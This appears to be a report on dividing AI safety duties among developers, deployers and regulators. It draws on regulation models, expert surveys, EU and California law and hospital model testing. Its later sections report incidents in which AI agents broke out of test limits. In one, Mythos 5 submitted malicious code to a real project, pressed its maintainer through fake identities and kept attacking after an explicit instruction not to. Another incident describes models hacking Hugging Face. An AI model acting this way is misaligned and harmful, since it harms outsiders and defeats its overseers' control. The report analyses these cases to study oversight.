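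Real projects seldom have figures like these, especially for the probability of harm. Rough estimates are often enough to rank the actors when the gap is wide, as in the first case, but not when it is narrow, as in the last. The calculation also treats a dollar of harm to a patient as equal to a dollar of the developer's costs, although the patient had no say and may never receive compensation. For some of the worst risks, the calculation adds nothing to the control test. For example, no hospital could stop a general-purpose model from helping a stranger build a weapon, however much it spent.

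### How a duty on one firm changes what another does

The hospital example assumes that everyone else carries on as before once somebody has accepted a duty. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show mathematically why that assumption can fail. Their model has a regulator, a developer that makes a general-purpose model, and a downstream firm that adapts it for a particular use. The players move in this order:

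1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the downstream firm or both.
2. The two firms agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model and brings it to a safety level *a*.
4. The downstream firm adapts it and brings it to a final level *b*, which cannot be lower than *a*.
5. The product earns revenue, and the firms share it.

Either firm can also walk away, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to final safety, and each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds:

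Developer's profit = *δrb* − *c₀a*²

Downstream firm's profit = (1 − *δ*)*rb* − *c₁*(*b* − *a*)²

Here *δ* is the developer's share of the revenue, *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c₀* and *c₁* set the two firms' costs. In the paper's main example, *r*, *c₀* and *c₁* all equal 1. The figures below use these values and keep the revenue split equal (*δ* = 1/2).

| Minimum safety required | Level the developer reaches | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
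|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 from the downstream firm only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 from the developer and 1.00 from the downstream firm | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With no regulation, each firm adds safety until the cost of adding a little more would equal the extra revenue, which happens at 0.25 each, for a total of 0.5. Requiring the downstream firm to bring the product's safety to at least 0.49 makes the product slightly less safe, because the developer stops contributing. The developer knows that the downstream firm must reach 0.49 whatever the developer does, so by contributing nothing it saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.005 in revenue. The downstream firm has to supply all the safety itself and barely breaks even, but it still does better than it would by walking away.

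With the same figures, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 lowers it by almost a quarter. A minimum of 0.5 or more cannot lower safety, because it is at least as high as the level the firms would choose without the rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that, under the model's assumptions, some weak minimum will lower safety whenever both firms receive part of the revenue. They also find that safety still falls in their 0.49 example when the firms bargain over the revenue split after hearing about the rule.

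Regulating both firms avoids the problem, and in the third row both earn more than they did without rules. They could not have reached that outcome through a promise alone, because once the developer had done its part, the downstream firm would earn more by adding 0.25 than by adding the 0.5 it had promised. An enforced minimum makes the promise credible, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

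The result depends on customers paying more for a safer product, both firms sharing the revenue, and costs rising increasingly steeply. It also requires that each firm can predict how the other will respond, and that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the minimum. The model leaves out the people who might be harmed. When Laufer and colleagues added performance as a second quality and simulated 49,686 games, safety again fell under weak rules aimed mostly at the downstream firm. They did not test these theoretical results against the behaviour of real companies.

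Two further assumptions in the model are doubtful for AI. The first is that the downstream firm cannot make the product less safe, when in practice fine-tuning can. The second is that safety improvements by one firm can substitute for those by the other. That is plausible for the accuracy of a medical tool, which both firms can improve, but a downstream firm cannot easily make up for dangerous knowledge that the developer left in the training data. The result is therefore best read as a warning against setting a low minimum for the downstream firm alone. Whoever sets such a minimum for the seller of a diabetes tool should also set one for the company that trained the underlying model.

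### Where experts place responsibility

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries who should deal with AI's risks. They used the Delphi method, an anonymous survey in several rounds. After each round, participants see the group's answers and reasons and can revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from fraud to dangerous capabilities. Participants rated responsibility only for risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

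For each risk, the experts rated seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation (how far the actor should lead efforts against the risk), capability (how far it has the necessary skills and resources) and causal influence (how far it causes or contributes to the harm). The experts also rated how vulnerable each actor was to the risk.

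Developers of general-purpose models received median responsibility ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received ratings in that range for most of them. Saeri and colleagues describe deployers as having moderate to high responsibility for many risks. The public and others affected by AI decisions received ratings of 2 to 3. Users were in between. Saeri and colleagues describe users' responsibility as "moderate" at most in their results, but as moderate to high for many risks in their discussion.

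The vulnerability ratings were almost the reverse. Users and affected people received 4 to 5 for nearly every risk, developers typically 3 to 4, and suppliers of computing power, cloud services and data only 2 for most risks. Such a gap is normal in other dangerous industries, such as aviation, where passengers do not inspect engines. But as Saeri and colleagues note, aviation has mandatory standards, enforcement and liability to make the responsible parties act, and the equivalents for AI are new or missing. The developer with no financial reason to make a $200,000 repair is a small example of the same problem.

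The experts did not all agree. One compared developers of general-purpose models to knife makers and wrote that users should carry more responsibility than developers, because nobody can make a general tool harmless without making it useless. Another thought cloud companies deserved more attention, because their prices affect whether smaller firms can afford to check their systems for bias. The experts agreed most about the actors at the extremes and less about those in the middle.

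Funders were not among the seven categories. The study's supplement lists general-purpose developers, specialised developers, deployers, infrastructure providers, governance actors, users and affected stakeholders. Its definition of infrastructure covers computing power, cloud services and data, but not money. The study therefore provides no evidence for or against giving duties to funders. The categories are also hard to match to real organisations. A hospital that runs the diabetes tool without changing it fits the definitions of both deployer and user, which the experts treated rather differently.

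Ratings of this kind cannot show how to divide the work, because every actor could receive a 5. A high rating is also ambiguous, because the definition has three parts. Governments might score 5 on a risk because they ought to act, even if they lack the skills. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so the ratings cannot identify the cheapest cost avoider.

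The panel was also unrepresentative of the people involved. About 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America, and only nine worked for a frontier AI company. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the analysis. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, so a larger panel would not necessarily settle them.

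The ratings are still useful for checking a draft division of duties. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Responsibility* page shows them in a matrix of risks and actors and marks where the experts reached consensus. If a draft leaves patients to watch for a risk that the panel assigned mainly to developers, its writer should be able to explain why.

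## Duties that model and system developers can meet

A model's developer can choose its training data, run it with the safeguards switched off, and decide not to release it. Nobody else in the value chain has these powers, so the developer is responsible for the duties that depend on them, even when a customer has more to lose. A firm that builds a product on another company's model, like the seller of the diabetes tool, has similar powers over its product but very few over the model.

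### From training data to withdrawal

Customers normally never see a model's training data, so only the developer can filter hazardous content out of it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) count this filtering among the most durable defences available, because a user cannot switch on a capability that the model never learned. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. They report that models trained on filtered data resist malicious fine-tuning far better than models patched afterwards, and do no worse on unrelated tasks. Filtering has limits, because a user can still supply dangerous information while the model is running, and researchers do not yet know which training content produces which capabilities.

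The developer also chooses how large a model to train. Tse and colleagues want the developer to estimate, before training, how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards, because that difference grows with scale. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a company check the main risks whenever it decides whether to proceed with a major stage or investment, so that it can stop before spending the money.

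Testing a model for dangerous capabilities requires access to it without its safeguards, and often a lot of computing power. A customer who asks a finished model how to make a pathogen will probably get a refusal, and will learn little about what the model can do. Even the developer's tests can be inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This caution seems right when the possible harm is so large.

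Developers can build safeguards into the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, or into the service around it, such as filters and account checks. Some safeguards work much better in the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the example of stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data. One developer can do this more reliably than many downstream firms that each add an overlapping safeguard, for much the same reason that one $200,000 repair was better than fifty hospital checks.

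The developer must also protect the model's weights (its trained parameters), because a thief who copies them gets the model without the filters and account checks. The developer decides which of its staff can access the weights. It also decides how to secure the computers that store them, although a cloud company may share that task.

Withholding a model is the strongest measure a developer can take, and probably the most expensive. Before release, the developer should compare the remaining risk with criteria it set in advance, leaving a margin for anything the tests missed. But keeping a model inside the company does not remove the risk. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had gone beyond their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Customers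 have no part in such tests, so the developer alone is responsible for containing them.

After release, a developer that hosts its own model can see how people use it. Someone who spreads an attack across ten products built on the same model may look harmless in each one, and only the model's host has the records to connect all ten. The host can then suspend the accounts. If a cloud company hosts the model, that company may hold the records, and the developer needs an agreement about who will monitor them.

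Correcting or withdrawing a model also requires control over it. The developer of a hosted model can retrain it, restore an earlier version for all users or shut the service down. Because changes can introduce new faults, Tse and colleagues ask developers to re-test the affected parts after any material change to the training data, the training methods, the tools the model can use or the way it is released.

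A system developer has parallel duties for its product. The software firm behind the diabetes tool decides which patients it is for, tests it on records like theirs, and fixes it when hospitals report errors. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, the provider of such a system will have to manage its risks continuously and state its accuracy in the instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues object that accuracy is a poor measure for AI agents because many of their tasks have no single correct answer. Accuracy suits the diabetes tool better because it eventually becomes clear whether a patient has developed kidney disease.

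### Whom the laws cover

The EU AI Act sets two levels of duty for providers of general-purpose models. Article 53 applies to nearly all of them and mainly requires documentation. Article 55 adds risk management duties for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when a model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet these duties, though a company may show compliance in another way. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, its safety chapter requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks and test the model as people will use it, including as an agent with tools. They must restrict or hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable.

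The code also divides the work inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the process works. The company must give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without computing time, for example, a risk officer cannot have a model tested.

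California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, covers far fewer developers. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

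| Rule | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models, with exemptions for some open-source models | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Evaluation and adversarial testing, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity |
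| SB 53, all frontier developers | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | A basic transparency report by the time of release; reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| SB 53, large frontier developers | The same, with revenues above $500 million | A published safety framework that the company must follow, summaries of its risk assessments, regular reports to the state on risks from internal use |

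At 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the model behind the diabetes tool would normally come under Article 53 alone. Its developer would have needed about sixteen times as much compute to reach California's threshold. A start-up that crossed that threshold but had little revenue would have to publish the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. California's legislature left smaller companies out to avoid burdening them, but acknowledged that their models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that further legislation may be needed.

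SB 53 also leaves out most everyday harm. Under the law, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A medical tool that gives thousands of patients wrong predictions would not normally qualify.

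### Where capacity runs out

Even the largest developer cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business. After early losses, the company improved the model and its oversight tools, and the business did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Anthropic had tested the product in real use, but different users still produced different failures. A general-purpose developer can reasonably have a duty to test for broad capabilities, publish the known limits and act on reports from users, but not a duty to prevent every bad result in every workplace.

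By contrast, a start-up that builds on another firm's model knows its product's purpose but has a limited view of the model. If it rents access over the internet, it sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Downloading an open-weight model solves only part of this problem, because the start-up still relies on the model card, the document that the developer publishes alongside the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the safety sections of these cards often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing the tests, the failures found or the conditions in which the safeguards weaken. Many cards also omit whether another AI system helped to train the model, so the start-up cannot tell where the model's safety behaviour came from.

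The start-up can still test its whole product on cases from its own field, repeat the tests when the underlying model changes, and decline to sell the product for a use it cannot test. If it lacks information from the model's provider, it can now complain to the AI Office through a dedicated channel, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A complaint may help eventually, but a small firm with a launch date will often need to choose another model.

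A university lab may have no security staff and no release process, and the person who trained the model may upload it on the day the paper comes out. The available scorecards on safety commitments cover companies, so there is little evidence on how often this happens. A large company's procedures would be excessive for most labs, whose models are usually far less capable. But publishing the weights is just as irreversible for a lab, so a second person should at least approve each release. The lab can ask the university's computing department to store the weights. If it cannot test a model for a plausible serious danger, it should find an outside tester or keep the weights private.

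### How well developers keep their commitments

The best recent evidence covers large companies, and it measures their published promises and disclosures better than their conduct. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

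Companies scored lowest on securing model weights. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The method counts a lack of public information as failure, but a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public. Wang and colleagues also consider the commitment a poor fit for some of the companies, which develop few models of their own. The scores therefore show that outsiders cannot check the security of most companies, which is a problem in itself, but they do not show that the security is bad.

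The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored highest, each with at least 60%. They are large or well-funded companies, so capacity may explain part of the difference, but they also signed up first and may publish more.

Companies have since written more detailed promises. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 such frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

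This is a demanding standard for a young industry. It may be fairer to compare companies with what at least one AI company already promises. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between this combined score and the median was largest in governance, where the scores were 75% and 20%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Lack of scientific knowledge is a weak excuse for those scores, because other industries have had internal auditors for decades.

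Companies can also change their commitments. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of these frameworks and checked whether each company's account of the revision disclosed the material changes. The accounts clearly announced about 36% of these changes, partially disclosed 34% and omitted 30%. Of the changes Zhu traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were less likely to announce these clearly than changes that strengthened one. An AI model did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. Weakening a commitment can be a reasonable correction, but a customer who relied on last year's framework would often not learn from the company's announcement what had changed.

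### What changes when a developer releases the weights

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it loses most of the control described so far. It can no longer see who uses the model, suspend users or fix the copies they have downloaded. According to Tse and colleagues, safety training is the only one of the developer's protections that still applies, and it is fragile. Researchers have broken the leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. A firm can also weaken the safeguards by accident when it trains the model further on ordinary data.

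The developer therefore has to finish much of its work before release. It has to test both the version it plans to publish and the most harmful version that somebody else could make from it. To test the second, its staff fine-tune the model for harmful tasks, edit the weights and measure what the modified model can do. Tse and colleagues also call for outside auditors to have full access to the weights. The table adapts their division of the work.

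| Task | What the developer finishes before release | What others can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting dangerous knowledge | Filters the training data | Nobody can filter the data behind a copy already downloaded |
| Testing | Tests versions modified for harm and compares them with models already available | Adapters, the firms that modify the model, test their own versions |
| Safeguards | Trains the model to resist tampering and supplies optional filters | Deployers install the filters or add their own |
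| Access | Chooses whether to release in stages, and to whom | Hosting platforms check who downloads the model from them |
| Monitoring | Adds marks that help to identify copies and sets up a channel for reports | Hosts and deployers watch for misuse where they can see it |
| Correction | Prepares an emergency plan | The developer can publish a fix, but adapters and deployers decide whether to install it |

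The framework sorts models into three zones. A green-zone model is suitable for full release because the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone maliciously fine-tunes the model. The developer restricts access to a yellow-zone model or releases it in stages, and suspends release of a red-zone model. The framework's example of a staged release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. Approved security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and the company published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

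Staging gives a developer time to learn about a model, but the last stage is as irreversible as an immediate release. The zones have no numerical limit and depend on a broad judgement about the model's capabilities, its likely users and society's ability to cope, which leaves a lot of discretion to a company that wants to publish. The framework also recommends comparing a new model with those already available, but Tse and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this approach, which is that releases that each add little risk can add a lot together.

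Others take on the duties in the last column only to the extent that they have control. A hosting platform can check the identity of people who download from it, but it cannot see copies on private computers, and restrictions on use often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has more control than one that rents access, because nobody else can change the model, but it also has more work because it must install fixes itself. Tse and colleagues leave open who is responsible when somebody modifies a released model to cause harm.

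### Developers under competitive pressure

Given this record, it is reasonable to ask whether companies racing one another should hold the largest share of the duties. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies, in their frameworks, measure risk relative to their competitors, which could allow standards to fall across the industry.

But moving the duties elsewhere would not solve the problem, because only developers have the access to carry them out. The objection is much stronger against letting developers judge their own work, and outside checks can address that while leaving the duties with developers.

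Independent evaluators are the most direct check, and the EU's code of practice gives them a significant role in assessing risk. SB 53 is weaker because it requires a large developer to describe its approach to outside assessment and report how far outsiders were involved, but sets no minimum. Outside tests are most useful if the developer agrees beforehand which results would stop the release.

Regulators can demand access to models, whereas evaluators can only request it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports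 that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. But the Commission's capacity is limited, with 36 people in its evaluation unit (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). After the Hugging Face incident, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

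Legal penalties make a broken promise more expensive, but California's are small. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026). For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $300 million. SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less, since they would then have fewer commitments to violate. The law requires a company to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its framework, but as Zhu points out, the company can justify a revision without listing each commitment it changed. The EU's approach is better here because the Act sets duties that the company did not write.

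Of these checks, outside evaluation before release probably matters most for the gravest risks, because published weights cannot be recalled, even if the developer is later fined. It still needs legal backing, or a company under pressure can shorten the tests. A customer or funder with some leverage can also ask who has the authority to stop a release and request a marked-up copy of each revision to the developer's framework. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks often leave that authority unclear. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of its main safety policy, and in the one that Zhu traced in full, all five material changes were marked.

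## Duties that deployers can meet

A hospital that buys the diabetes tool cannot retrain the underlying model or inspect its training data, but it decides whether to use the tool, for which patients and on which records. It also decides what the tool may do without a clinician's approval, who supervises it and when to switch it off. The firm that sold the tool can advise on these decisions but cannot make them.

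### From decisions to duties

Article 26 of the EU AI Act turns most of these decisions into legal duties for deployers of high-risk systems, although it will not apply before December 2027. The table compares its requirements with what a careful deployer would do anyway.

| What the deployer controls | Duty | What Article 26 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use the system | Have a named person approve it, on evidence from the deployer's own cases | No test before use, but public authorities may not use a system that should be in the EU's database and is missing from it |
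| Purpose | Keep to the uses for which the developer built and tested the system | Follow the provider's instructions |
| Data | Check that the records going in resemble those the system was designed for | Use relevant and sufficiently representative input data, as far as the deployer controls them |
| Permissions | Give the system the least access that lets it do the job | Nothing specific |
| Supervision | Give supervisors the time, information and authority to overrule the system | Appoint supervisors with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
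| Monitoring | Compare the system's outputs with what actually happened | Monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months |
| Switching off | Decide in advance what would trigger a suspension and who can order it | Suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities if the system appears to present a risk; report serious incidents immediately |

Article 26 also requires deployers to inform people. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. If a system is high-risk because of its use, such as hiring, the deployer must tell the people about whom the system makes or helps make decisions. A job applicant would therefore be told about the system, but a patient would not have the same right under Article 26 if the diabetes tool is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

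The article does not require deployers to test a tool in their own setting or to decide what an agent is permitted to do. A hospital could follow the instructions, supply suitable records and appoint a trained supervisor without checking whether the tool works on its own patients. Permissions matter little for a tool that only displays a risk score, but an agent that can write to patient records, order tests and send messages needs a separate decision about each power. The EU wrote the Act before agents were in wide use, and Gardhouse and colleagues find its approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

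A deployer's strongest power is deciding whether to use a system at all, but a deployer can easily lose that power by accident. In a 2023 survey, nearly four in five of the US hospitals that used predictive models got some of them from their electronic records supplier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. When a prediction appears in software the hospital already pays for, staff may start to rely on it before anyone has decided that they should.

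### How many hospitals test their models

That survey also provides some evidence on whether deployers can test what they use. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues analysed answers from 2,425 acute-care hospitals and published the results in *Health Affairs*. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that about 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, most often to predict how inpatients' health would develop. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias, which means checking whether a model works less well for some groups of patients.

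Hospitals with higher operating margins and those in larger systems were more likely to test their models. So were hospitals that had developed their own models, probably because building and testing a model require similar skills. Nong describes the result as a digital divide. Rural hospitals and others with few resources are the least able to test models but have the most reason to, because they buy models "off the shelf" that may have been designed for patients very different from theirs.

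Hospitals' answers to the 2024 survey showed some improvement. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 71% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy and 57% had done so for bias. But only 41% of the independent hospitals among them had tested that many for accuracy, compared with 76% of those in larger systems. Three-quarters of the hospitals also reported that more than one person or committee was accountable for evaluation, which helps only if they don't each rely on the others to do it.

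Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and many did not respond. The survey asked each hospital what share of its models it had evaluated, so a quick spreadsheet comparison and a careful trial could both count. The true rate of adequate testing is probably lower than these figures suggest.

Money does not explain all of the gap. According to Fierce Healthcare, hospitals that used models to predict inpatient risks were more likely to test them than hospitals that used models for billing or outpatient follow-up. Nong and her colleagues suspect that hospitals mistakenly regard administrative tools as less risky. A model used to choose which outpatients get a follow-up call can harm patients who are left out, and a hospital that already tests its inpatient models has the skills to test this one too.

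### What one hospital system found when it tested

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and each hour of delay in treating it is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Epic, a large supplier of electronic records, built a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis.

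The usual measure of such a model is its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who does not. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan's health system reported an AUROC of 0.63 on their own patients, which *Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes as "far below advertised performance". The model missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising an alert in 18% of all hospital stays.

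*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results elsewhere ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The formula was the same in every hospital, so much of the variation probably came from differences in patients, record-keeping and how researchers defined sepsis. Epic could not have discovered all of this on its own, but each hospital could have checked how well the formula worked there by comparing past predictions with patients' diagnoses.

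Epic released a second version in November 2022, which is trained on the records of the hospital that uses it rather than relying on one fixed formula. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested this version on 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems and found AUROC values between 0.82 and 0.92. This was much better than the first version, but performance still varied considerably between institutions, and only a small share of the many alerts staff received were correct. The study advises each hospital to run its own validation. Local training arguably makes this more important, since each hospital now runs a version that nobody else has tested.

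A good AUROC is compatible with a large number of false alarms, because most patients do not develop sepsis. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop it, and the model catches 80% of them but also raises an alert for 20% of the others:

Correct alerts = 0.80 × 50 = 40

False alerts = 0.20 × 950 = 190

Share of alerts that are correct = 40 ÷ 230 ≈ 17%

The hospital can reduce false alerts by raising the score that triggers one, but the model will then miss more patients. The best setting depends on how many alerts the staff can handle and how much harm a missed case does. The hospital can judge both better than Epic can.

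### Who controlled what in the UK test

A skilled, well-funded deployer can still give a system too much freedom, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, did in July 2026. AISI is an unusual deployer because it runs models to find out how dangerous they are, but it still counts as one because it was using other organisations' models in its own work and set the conditions they ran under.

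AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents, using seven models, had to find protected data in a simulated network. In ten of those runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

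| Condition | Who controlled it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Anthropic | Mythos 5 did not reliably respect the limits of its task |
| Filters against cyber misuse | The developers, but AISI could disable them as a trusted tester | AISI switched them off to measure the models' full abilities |
| Internet access | AISI | AISI left it on so that the agents could download tools |
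| Instructions | AISI | AISI did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, and some task descriptions contained errors |
| Monitoring | AISI | General security monitoring caught unusual traffic, but nothing watched the test itself as it ran |
| Acceptance of the code | The project's maintainer | The maintainer rejected it |

The two organisations largely agree about this division. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access was on and the safeguards were off, but it also investigates what the behaviour shows about the model. Its count of nine runs out of 43 for Mythos 5 is consistent with AISI's. In its first response, Anthropic had called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate such agents safely, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in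 August.

AISI acknowledges that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour. Some errors in its task descriptions led agents to believe they could not solve the exercise within its limits. But Mythos 5 also went beyond those limits in some runs where it had everything it needed, so the errors do not fully explain the behaviour.

AISI's researchers later investigated how much it would have helped to give the model better instructions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the task in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample, although it usually recognised, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person. The researchers then added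 an explicit instruction not to attack, and the model still attacked in three of 25 samples. They note that a deployer would often put such an instruction in the system's main instructions instead, where it might work better.

Deployers have good reason to rely more on permissions than on instructions. A hospital's agent may message patients even if it has been told not to, but if it has no access to the messaging system, it would first have to find a way in. The hospital decides whether to grant that access, however well or badly the developer trained the agent.

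AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own work. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, before resuming most of them around the start of October. Later that month, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm from models "regardless of whether they behave as expected". AISI also admitted that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved. Any deployer can make this mistake when a supplier replaces the model behind a familiar product, so deployers should review permissions again whenever the model changes.

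The incident does not show how often agents would behave like this in ordinary use. Normal customers usually cannot switch off the developer's filters, and few ask an agent to break into anything. But the developer and AISI were both responsible, the developer for the model's training and AISI for the access it gave the model.

### When human supervision works

Deployers often rely on a person to catch what other safeguards miss. Laws encourage this, and Article 26 of the EU AI Act lists sensible qualities for a supervisor. But supervision often fails because the supervisor lacks time, information or authority.

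In the sepsis example, a nurse who spends ten minutes checking each of the 230 alerts would need more than 38 hours. A hospital that has set aside ten hours will get either 60 proper checks or 230 very quick ones. Because five out of six alerts are false, the nurse will also learn that dismissing them is usually right. With a tool that is usually correct, the opposite habit is just as likely. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that people who approve an AI system's recommendations may eventually rubber-stamp them, and leaves it to the organisation using the system to prevent this through training and procedures. Training is useful, but checking every alert properly would still take 28 hours more than the hospital has set aside.

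Supervisors also need information that does not come from the system itself. A clinician who sees only a risk score has nothing to compare it with. A written explanation from the model may not help, since the same paper points out that it can be plausible without being the real reason for the decision. In the UK investigation, Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real. They found many invalid arguments, and all the clearly invalid ones favoured the conclusion that the person was simulated. A supervisor who relied on the model's reasoning could have concluded that nobody was in danger. A patient's laboratory results, or a log of what an agent did, are better evidence.

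Authority depends partly on what happens to people who use it. A clinician may be formally allowed to overrule the diabetes tool but have to justify it in writing each time, while nobody asks for a justification when a clinician accepts a wrong prediction. Most people in that position will soon stop overruling the tool. A supervisor should be able to suspend it immediately and explain afterwards.

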